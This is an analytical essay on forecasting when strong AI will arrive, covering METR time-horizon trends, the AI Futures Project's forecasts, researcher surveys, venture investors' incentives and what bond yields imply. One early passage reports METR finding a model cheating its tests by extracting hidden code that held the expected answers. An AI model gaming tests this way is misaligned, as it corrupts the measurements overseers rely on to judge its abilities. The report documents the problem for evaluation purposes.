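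So far the trend has held. With a four-month doubling time, Mythos Preview's 50% horizon would grow from 17.4 hours to a 40-hour working week in about five months, by September 2026. In November, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. METR had added much longer tasks by then, so the comparison is rough. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January revision, had said that companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 once this spending made up a large share of their computing budgets. The doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown yet.

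It is also getting harder to tell whether the trend continues. METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used until the autumn, because only 5 of the 228 took people that long. For 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. Cheating is another problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found it exploiting flaws in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest and lowest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at the four-month rate. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. The full title of its November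 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, both of the AI Futures Project, use this trend to predict the arrival of an "automated coder". They define that arrival as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had used a doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, because METR's revised trend was faster and new models had kept up with it.

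Kokotajlo also changed a second input. He had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three working years, and he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so three working years were 12.3 doublings away. Under the formula, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by roughly 18 months, and cutting the requirement to one year brings it forward by roughly six more. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than this because the project's full model is more complicated than the formula. METR's data support the shorter doubling time, but the six months from the lower requirement depend on one person's impression of one model.

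By August, the team had decided that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for predicting dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

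Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which the team found mildly encouraging. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and they admitted they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. After weighing everything, Kokotajlo arrived at a median of November 2027, Brendan Halstead at January 2029 and Lifland at January 2030. These dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible.

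METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI itself. Five days later, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) said that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this milestone only a 50% chance before 2029.

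The team's August model had performed badly. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. The team reported this and looked for the fault, but reached no strong conclusions. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. That figure deserves little weight, since it comes from a small share of the simulations in a model that had just failed. Extending the recent rate of progress gave a date between July and September 2027.

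The new evidence is also less certain than a change of a year or more might suggest. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included.

### From a speed-up to its causes

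Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate in a causal model. An AI system's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before if they used to supply half of all progress, or two and a half times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds. Because the speed-up is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

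Better algorithms require researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that output grows with the square root of each, so tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times as much research labour. Keeping up the pace takes still more because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. The company's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. If the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

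This method lets a critic challenge one step at a time. If labour accounted for two-thirds of research output instead of half, for example, the range of four to nine would fall to about three to five. But the match with the staff's reports is weaker support than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The August update cites an experiment by METR that found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4 on average in an April survey. METR thought its result was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

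### From coding scores to strong AI

Most of these forecasts are weakest where they move from measured performance on software tasks to AI that can do most intellectual work. Lifland expects AI to take over coding and then AI research, which would speed up research enough to supply the remaining skills. In November, he and his co-authors put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo that month, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation.

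Longer software horizons on METR's curve would not settle this disagreement, because Erdil can accept the whole curve and still hold that view. He doubts that AI could keep improving itself for long without more chips. If the improvements soon run out, companies might have an automated coder by 2028 and still need many years, more chips and new kinds of training data to automate the rest of the economy.

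METR's findings give some support to both. AI did worse on messier tasks, and its scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. That range seems to support Erdil, but METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. If the horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software but doubles just as fast, that field is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at the four-month rate. A delay until 2040 would require AI to improve much more slowly at some important kinds of work, or that work to depend on something these tests don't measure.

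Judgement may be such a skill. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can easily train a model on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take months to see whether the choice was good. Lifland can reply that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic despite this weakness, but much of the evidence for this also comes from tasks with clear answers.

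Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, because ability has no unit comparable to a degree of temperature. Measuring tasks in hours doesn't solve this, because nobody knows whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks takes as much extra ability as going from 100 hours to 200. A forecaster can therefore say that the time horizon doubles every four months, but not that AI becomes twice as capable. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The graph alone can't support that conclusion, since somebody has to decide which horizon would be enough, and Kokotajlo's estimate of that horizon fell by two-thirds after he saw one new model.

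Lifland was much less certain in August than his median suggests. He gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. Three months later he expected something more advanced in 2027. Future evidence could still show whether he or Erdil is wrong. Lifland will have been wrong about how far coding ability carries over if AI can do month-long software projects by 2028 but companies still need people for most office work several years later. If the pace of AI research keeps doubling without a matching increase in chips, Erdil will have been wrong about what limits it.

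### How settled are researchers' beliefs?

Surveys of researchers collect many expert judgements without asking for a model, and their results depend heavily on the wording. The clearest sign is in the 2023 survey, where the median date for the automation of all jobs (2116) was 69 years later than the one for HLMI (2047). Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date reflects economic deployment as well as capability, which could explain part of the gap. But they also report that changing the wording can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

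For comparison, the median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out and changed many people's view of the field. Rewording the question therefore matters about as much as that year's events. Most respondents probably don't have a settled date in mind and work one out when asked, starting from whatever the question makes them think of, so the 2047 median is a poor guide to what researchers firmly believe. The direction of change is more trustworthy, because the median for full automation also moved earlier, by 48 years, as did estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power.

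### A second test

Readers can also test a prediction before its date arrives by asking how far the date would move if the evidence changed. Someone who uses the time-horizon formula can calculate that each month added to the doubling time adds 5.75 months to the wait for a one-working-month horizon. A speaker who only feels confident has no formula to answer with, and may keep saying "a few years" whether a new model is impressive or disappointing.

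A forecaster's date can shift with mood, so any change has to follow from the inputs, whether it makes the date earlier or later. Lifland and Kokotajlo do well on this. Anyone can enter different values into their published model and see the new date. They have also reported evidence for later dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

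A model with many adjustable inputs can also make a change of mood look like a calculation. Kokotajlo shortened his requirement for an automated coder, but it is hard to tell whether this reflected evidence or mood, because he hadn't said beforehand which achievements would lead him to shorten it, or by how much. The difference is easiest to see when forecasters say in advance how new evidence would change their forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala recommend a related check for models, varying the inputs to see whether the prediction breaks down.

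A forecaster who already expected a 17-hour horizon by April has no reason to change their date when the measurement is 17 hours. Forecasters who can predict that next month's evidence will make their dates earlier should make them earlier now. The AI Futures Project's dates became earlier in April, August and November 2026. This is weak evidence that the team was too slow to react, because if earlier and later moves are equally likely, three moves in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time.

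### Can experts be right without a model?

A defender of expert judgement may reply that this asks for too much. An experienced doctor can sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why, and researchers who work with unreleased models every day may similarly notice things that no benchmark captures. A written forecasting model can be precise and still leave out what matters most, as the AI Futures Project's model did in August.

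In 2025, the model from Lifland's team gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an automated coder. Lifland chose 2030 instead, to allow for problems nobody had thought of. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date, but by November the evidence favoured dates even earlier than the model's.

Doctors and chess players learn from thousands of cases in which they soon find out whether they were right. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting strong AI. Researchers do get quick feedback on smaller questions, such as whether the next model will pass a certain test, and their instincts about those may be very good. But Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They can't all be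 accurate, so if some of them can predict timelines well, a job at an AI company isn't enough to identify them.

In practice, judgement and modelling are hard to separate. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for coding uplift is longer than the 3.6 months he got from staff surveys, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, who felt progress was slower. The April update also gave some weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research soon. It argued that if nobody at the companies thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some researchers' belief that it is possible must count slightly in its favour.

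An expert without a model can still pass the second test. A researcher might say, "I expect strong AI by 2032, but if no system can run a month-long research project by the end of 2028, I'll move that to 2037." The researcher may not be able to explain either date, but has said what evidence would change the forecast and by how much.

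## How venture investors come to expect strong AI soon

Venture investors can have good reasons to buy a stake in a company that is trying to build strong AI, and to talk confidently about it, without thinking that strong AI is likely to come soon. Buying the stake still looks like a firmer commitment than naming a date in an interview, because investors can back their expectations with large sums of money, which few researchers can do.

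A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension funds, university endowments and other outside investors, called limited partners. The firm's own partners use the money to buy stakes in young private companies. They typically have ten years, plus up to three years of extensions, to turn those stakes into cash, usually by selling to a larger company or listing shares on a stock exchange. The partners usually keep about a fifth of the profit. They also charge a yearly fee of around 2% of the fund, whether or not the fund makes a profit. Most young companies return little, so a fund's results depend on a few very large successes.

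### How they choose companies

*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. The firms considered about 100 companies for each one they funded. When asked what mattered in choosing, 95% named the founding team and 47% ranked it most important, while 37% ranked something about the business first, such as its product or market. And 44% said they often made investment decisions on gut feeling.

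Many venture investors did little formal forecasting. A fifth did not forecast a company's cash flows, and the share was 31% among firms that specialise in very young companies. Those that did forecast mostly looked three to six years ahead, and only 3% of all firms looked seven years ahead or more. They reported that fewer than 30% of their companies met their projections. Only 11% analysed their past investments quantitatively, so most had no systematic way to find out which of their instincts were sound.

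Relying on judgement makes sense when a company is a year old and has no sales to extrapolate. But investors who choose this way seldom have to estimate when strong AI will arrive. A partner can fund a new AI laboratory because its founders are brilliant, without deciding whether 2030 is a more plausible date than 2045.

The survey is ten years old and didn't ask about AI. Investors in today's largest AI companies probably behave more like the survey's late-stage specialists, only 7% of whom made no cash-flow forecasts. But forecasting a company's revenue is different from forecasting strong AI.

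### What an investment reveals

Suppose a stake will return 30 times the money if strong AI arrives during the life of the fund, and half the money if it doesn't. If p is the probability that it arrives, the average return is

30p + 0.5(1 − p).

The investor breaks even when p, the chance that strong AI arrives in time, is 0.5/29.5, or about 1.7%. An investor who puts that chance at 5% expects to nearly double the money on average, even though they think strong AI is 95% likely not to arrive in time.

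Investors want to do better than break even. The firms that Gompers and colleagues surveyed told their limited partners to expect about 3.5 times their money. The table shows how the lowest probability that justifies the deal changes with the target return and the terms.

| Deal | Return with strong AI | Return without it | Average return wanted | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 30× | 0.5× | 1× | 1.7% |
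| Higher target | 30× | 0.5× | 3.5× | 10% |
| Ten times the price | 3× | 0.05× | 1× | 32% |
| Company profitable anyway | 30× | 1.5× | 1× | 0% |

An investor who bought into an AI company early and cheaply may have thought strong AI very unlikely, whereas one who pays ten times as much for the same stake needs to be much more confident in it. But this is true only if the company needs strong AI to succeed. If it can make good money from coding assistants and customer service, as in the last row, we can't tell from the investment when the investor expects strong AI.

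Investors don't always think a company is worth the price they pay. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, over 90% of respondents thought that "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, were overvalued. Just under 40% had invested in a unicorn, and they were as likely as the others to call unicorns overvalued. The researchers were puzzled that people kept buying.

### Pressure to sound confident

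Public statements are even weaker evidence, because an investor gains from some of them whether or not they are true. Good founders can choose among investors. The firms in the survey made 1.7 formal offers for every deal they closed, so they often lost to a rival or saw a deal fall through. A founder who believes strong AI is three years away may well prefer a partner who shares that belief to one who wants to argue about it.

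The same firms also have to win over limited partners, and 84% of those who answered the question intended to raise another fund. In follow-up interviews with 29 venture capitalists, some said they looked for "hot" sectors because they believed their limited partners paid them to do so. Others deliberately avoided such sectors, and a third group said they backed the best deals regardless of sector.

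Optimism can also raise the value of a venture firm's existing investments. If new investors come to expect strong AI soon, they will pay more for shares in a company's next funding round, and the earlier investors can report a gain before the company has earned anything. The leaders of AI companies benefit similarly from higher share prices.

Investors set prices partly by imitating each other. In the survey, 80% said the valuations of comparable companies were important when they decided what to offer. One enthusiastic purchase can therefore raise the price of the next company, even if the second buyer has learned nothing new about AI. Investors also get 20% of their deals through referrals from other investors, so several firms may be acting on a single opinion.

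Fear of missing a winner also pushes investors toward expecting strong AI soon. An investor who backs a failure loses only the stake, but one who turns down the company that builds strong AI misses a return of 30 times the stake and may have to explain the decision for years. When payoffs are this uneven, it can be sensible to act on a small chance, but it is a mistake for the investor, or someone listening, to start treating that chance as a likely outcome.

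Investors may still be right. They see private data on revenue growth and customer retention long before the public does. On average, the firms in the survey spent 118 hours investigating each company they funded and called ten references. Gompers and colleagues cite research showing that venture funds have, on average, beaten the stock market after fees. If start-ups across a portfolio stopped hiring junior programmers because AI did the work, their investors would be among the first to know.

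Investors also lose money when they are wrong, but most of it belongs to the limited partners, and the final result may not be known for ten years, after the firm has raised its next fund. More importantly, investors are penalized for choosing the wrong company rather than for a wrong forecast about AI. An investor who expected strong AI in 2027 and bought shares in a company that became very profitable without it will do extremely well, and may be praised for foresight.

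### Sequoia's definition and Sequoia's forecast

In their January essay, the partners at Sequoia Capital defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and announced that it had arrived. Almost nothing could count against this claim, since chatbots could already figure some things out in 2023 and AI will probably still fail at others in 2030. The partners concede that agents invent facts, lose track of what they are doing and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach, but all of these failures are compatible with their definition. The announcement is sentiment, judged by what the partners would accept as a miss.

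The essay also addresses customers, in a loose sense. It tells founders that their plans for 2030 have become possible in 2026, and it lists AI products that people can already "hire", including Harvey, which does legal work, and OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions. Sequoia has invested in both.

Further down, though, the partners make a proper forecast. From METR's older estimate that time horizons double about every seven months, they conclude that agents should reliably complete tasks that take a human expert a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. Their arithmetic is sound. They put the reliable horizon at about 30 minutes in January 2026. Reaching an eight-hour day takes four doublings, or 28 months, which gives May 2028. A working year of 2,000 hours takes 12 doublings, which gives early 2033, and a century takes between 18 and 19, which gives late 2036.

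So far that forecast looks too cautious. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was already 3.1 hours in April, and at the recent doubling time of four months, the best models would pass eight hours by about October. If "reliably" means something much stricter, such as 99% success, 2028 might still be about right. The partners' announcement drew far more attention than this extrapolation, but only the extrapolation helps us assess their judgement.

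### A public scorecard and "AGI 2027"

Few investors grade their old predictions in public, but Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report has done so since 2018. Its scorecard now covers 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial success counts as half a hit. The latest round, covering 2025 to 2026, had two hits, five partial successes and three misses.

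Without probabilities attached to the predictions, a 48% success rate could be excellent or dreadful. If Benaich had given each prediction an even chance, about 34 or 35 should have come true, and 33 did. If he had been 90% sure of each, about 62 should have come true. The record therefore shows only that he would have been wrong to be nearly certain about all of them. We can't tell from it whether he was more confident about the hits than about the misses, and being so is a large part of what makes a forecaster useful.

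A hit rate also depends on how hard the predictions are. In 2024 the report correctly predicted that challengers would fail to meaningfully weaken the chip maker Nvidia's position, which most people would have expected. In 2021 it predicted that ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, would reach a market value of $500 billion, but a year later ASML was worth about $165 billion. The ASML prediction was bolder and much more precise, yet the two count equally in the hit rate. A forecaster could easily raise the rate by making more predictions like the one about Nvidia.

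The grades and the reasons for them are public too, so anyone can disagree with them. One 2021 prediction was that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy on a standard test with ten times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It was graded a hit even though Google's MaxViT fell short on both measures, reaching 89.53% against a target of 90.88% with about five times fewer parameters. A prediction that regulators would investigate an AI media company over the 2024 American election was graded a partial success, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." A stricter grader would lower the score somewhat.

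The 2026 list has nine new predictions, most of them quite specific. One is that an autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. That would be strong evidence that AI can take over AI research, and a grader could look for a published comparison. Another is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI, so a grader could probably justify any of the three grades by choosing a reasonable definition. The earlier record is little help in judging this prediction, because none of the 69 graded predictions was about when AGI would arrive.

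### Two believers and a doubter

Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm was an early backer of OpenAI, predicted in a 2025 podcast interview that within five years AI would be able to do about 80% of the work in most economically valuable jobs. The deadline is in 2030, so the prediction is still open. It is more specific than Sequoia's announcement because it includes a quantity and a date. But "able to" is ambiguous, since a system might do 80% of an accountant's tasks in a demonstration while no accounting firm trusts it with them. Doing 80% of a nurse's or an electrician's work would also require very good robots.

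Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than people would arrive by about 2035. This prediction is also unresolved, and may remain so after 2035, because nobody has a scale on which one mind can be 10,000 times smarter than another. Even if AI has cured most cancers by then, Son and a critic could disagree about whether it had reached that level. SoftBank has since become one of OpenAI's largest investors, so Son has acted on his belief, but we can't infer from an investment how probable he thinks the outcome is.

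Other investors doubt that AI will upend the economy quickly. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, asked how anyone who believes that AGI is close could justify backing a start-up that needs five to ten years to pay off. In *If AGI Is Coming, Why Invest in Anything?*, an investor at the early-stage firm Founder Collective replies that technology takes time to spread, as smartphones took a decade to reach 70% of Americans. The investor adds that energy shortages may allow "a few more decades of relative normalcy". The firm backed the self-driving car company Cruise in 2014, and cars that can drive themselves anywhere were still out of reach when the investor wrote.

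These arguments about adoption are reasonable, but they don't establish how soon a capable system will exist. The investor even thinks it very likely that AI will soon make better decisions about cancer treatment. But the essay gives no probability, and its one prediction with a clear deadline is almost certain to come true: within ten years, people won't hand over dating, dining, childbirth or décor "entirely" to machines. Doubt also suits a venture investor's business, because someone who raises ten-year funds needs limited partners to believe that ordinary start-ups will still be worth something in ten years.

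### What bond prices imply

Government bonds show what a much larger group of investors expects, most of whom have no AI company to promote. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that if these investors expected transformative AI, real interest rates would be high. A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. Investors can read it directly from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices.

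The argument starts from the way people spread their spending over time. Someone who expects to be very rich in ten years has little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow. If most people expect this, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract the few who are willing to save. The prospect of extinction has the same effect, since nobody needs savings after it. In the standard model, known as the Ramsey rule, the real rate is

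r = ρ + γg

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. A yearly risk of extinction is simply added to r. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that raises world growth above 30% a year, or that wipes out humanity, and growth of 30% would give a real rate of 31%.

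They also found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates, measured by inflation-linked bonds, preceded higher growth over the following 10 to 20 years. This is modest support for a link between real rates and growth, because the data cover only a few decades, the periods overlap, and nobody has ever observed growth near 30%.

In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that because 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, either transformative AI was probably far off or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They preferred this test to share prices, which are hard to interpret because rapid growth might raise them but extinction would make shares worthless.

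The test detects near-certainty better than it detects a modest chance. A bond's price is an average over all the futures that investors consider possible. Suppose they see a 25% chance that great wealth or human extinction will make a payment 30 years from now worth almost nothing to them today. The price of a 30-year bond then falls by about a quarter, which adds only about one percentage point to its yearly yield. A 50% chance adds about 2.4 points, and a 90% chance about eight. If Kokotajlo and Patel are right that strong AI would transform the economy, a real yield of 3% is hard to reconcile with their confidence. But that yield could include a 25% chance if it would otherwise have been 2%.

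Ten-year bonds are more sensitive to early dates. In the same simple model, a 25% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% five years from now adds about two points to the ten-year yield.

### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Strong AI might arrive without very fast economic growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. If investors agree with them, low real rates are very weak evidence of when AI will match people at most intellectual work. Halperin partly agrees. In a March interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), he said that 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates, and that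 the interest-rate argument only rules out the extreme scenario arriving soon.

Growth might also fail to raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. In models of this kind, the gains go mainly to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets that rate expect to become poorer and save more. Chow and colleagues' argument works best if the gains are widely shared. An earlier Marginal Revolution post, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new goods, such as treatments that add healthy decades to a life, people may want to save for them even if they expect to be rich.

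Evidence on how bond investors react to AI news supports the critics more than the original argument. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas they should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for AGI earlier. No group of three or fewer releases accounted for the pattern.

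Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI. The investors' expectations are much less clear. In the simple model, a typical release made them lower their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 points, or their yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Expecting less growth would be a strange reaction to faster AI progress. Maresca's explanation fits the falling yields better, as does the argument in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would help the government pay its debts and so make its bonds safer.

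Yields may depend on who gains from AI as well as on how fast it improves. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell after companies released models they kept under their own control, but rose after releases that anyone could download. If yields tracked only the expected date of strong AI, both kinds of release should have moved them in the same direction.

### Real rates in 2026

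Real rates are no longer low by recent standards. The 30-year real rate was 2.75% when Halperin spoke in March. In August, the Treasury auctioned 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest since it resumed selling them in 2010 (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The ten-year real rate was 2.92% on 16 November, according to Treasury figures quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

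AI may have caused some of the rise in rates even if nobody expects 30% growth. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) reported that large technology companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about twice as much as in all of 2025. Companies that borrow this much to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which pushes rates up. Their borrowing reflects their managers' expectations of profit from AI, which are part of the optimism that the bond market was supposed to check. Governments were also borrowing heavily, with the American deficit heading for about 6% of national income, and investors expected central banks to raise rates.

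A sharp fall in AI shares in the autumn offered a way to separate these causes. If AI spending had been holding long-term yields up, yields should have dropped when investors began to doubt that spending. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that they hardly moved in the first week of November and attributed the high yields to government debt instead. But MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reported that yields had fallen sharply in October while AI shares were falling, and explained this as frightened investors buying safe bonds. One week of trading can't settle the question, particularly when investors buy bonds for safety while revising their views on AI.

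According to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026), the ten-year real interest rate peaked at 4.41% in January 2000, during the technology boom. At the time, many investors expected the internet to raise productivity for years. In November 2026 the rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower. Halperin thought in March that AI could plausibly bring a repeat of the late-1990s boom, with a surge in growth and large profits for AI companies, and that explosive growth might follow about 20 years later.

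## Why company leaders and commentators sound confident

Company leaders and commentators make their forecasts in public, where a confident forecast can bring attention, money and staff even if it later turns out to be wrong. Bond buyers, by contrast, reveal their expectations through the prices they pay, and few have to defend a predicted date in an interview.

### Bold forecasts get noticed

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who commented or advised on politics and economics professionally to put probabilities on future events. By 2003 he had collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 of them. Many questions offered three outcomes, such as growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. On average the experts did no better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance. Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* also reported that famous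 experts were less accurate than obscure ones. The least accurate experts tended to explain everything with one big idea and to be very sure of it, which makes them appealing interview guests.

The link between media appearances and confidence is only a correlation, and the questions weren't about strong AI. Producers may pick confident guests, or regular appearances may make guests more confident. Either way, the experts the public hears most often are not the best forecasters.

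A bold forecast that comes true can mislead people too. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang's 2010 paper *Predicting the Next Big Thing* examined the *Wall Street Journal*'s twice-yearly survey of about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. Economists who correctly predicted extreme outcomes more often, meaning outcomes at least 20% above or below the average forecast, were less accurate overall. The economist with the most of these successes had by far the worst record.

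Suppose inflation is 2% in nine years out of ten and 5% in the other. An economist who always forecasts 5% is wrong by 2.7 points on average, while one who always forecasts 2% is wrong by only 0.3. But only the first can say from then on that they predicted the bad year.

Some forecasters may be bold on purpose. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum studied twenty years of American economic forecasts and reported in 1999 that the forecasters whose pay depended most on publicity strayed furthest from the consensus.

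Famous speakers don't seem to lose much attention when their AI predictions miss their dates. Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In 2025 he expected digital superintelligence by the end of 2026 at the latest. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, in a post that drew 1.5 million views. The claims differ, but each put the event less than two years away. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complains that most of the media doesn't know how to handle such predictions. Marcus twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no reply.

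### Promises that attract money and staff

Predicting a technology can change what people build. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, a 2006 paper by Mads Borup and colleagues, centres on this effect. It calls expectations "performative" because they attract investment, give people roles and guide what they prepare for. For example, chip makers planned to keep up with Moore's law because they expected their rivals to, and their combined spending helped to keep the trend going.

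In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on documents that Anthropic had prepared to raise money from investors. They described a future model ten times as capable as the best then available, which would cost about $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic suggested that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. It raised $450 million the next month, and in September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion.

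That money paid for computing power and researchers, so the forecast helped to produce the better models it described. We can't tell how much of the money the forecast brought in, since Amazon also wanted Anthropic as a customer for its chips and data centres. The promise about the economy has proved harder to fulfil. AI had not yet had a large effect on employment or output by October 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

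Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who funds AI work, said in a podcast interview transcribed by Singju Post (2025) that the promise of a data centre that works as a "superbrain" was so palpable that people were "going crazy", although the economics were unproven. He estimated that a company that spends $50 billion on equipment that lasts three or four years needs $10 to $15 billion a year in revenue to pay for it, and said that in most places this revenue didn't exist yet.

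A leader's forecast is partly a plan, because promising strong AI can raise money that makes it more likely. Suppose strong AI would have a 20% chance of arriving by 2032 if nobody promised it, and the promises raise enough money to make the chance 30%. A leader who says 30% is right, although an outsider who ignored the fundraising would have thought it too high. A forecast of 90% would still be much too high.

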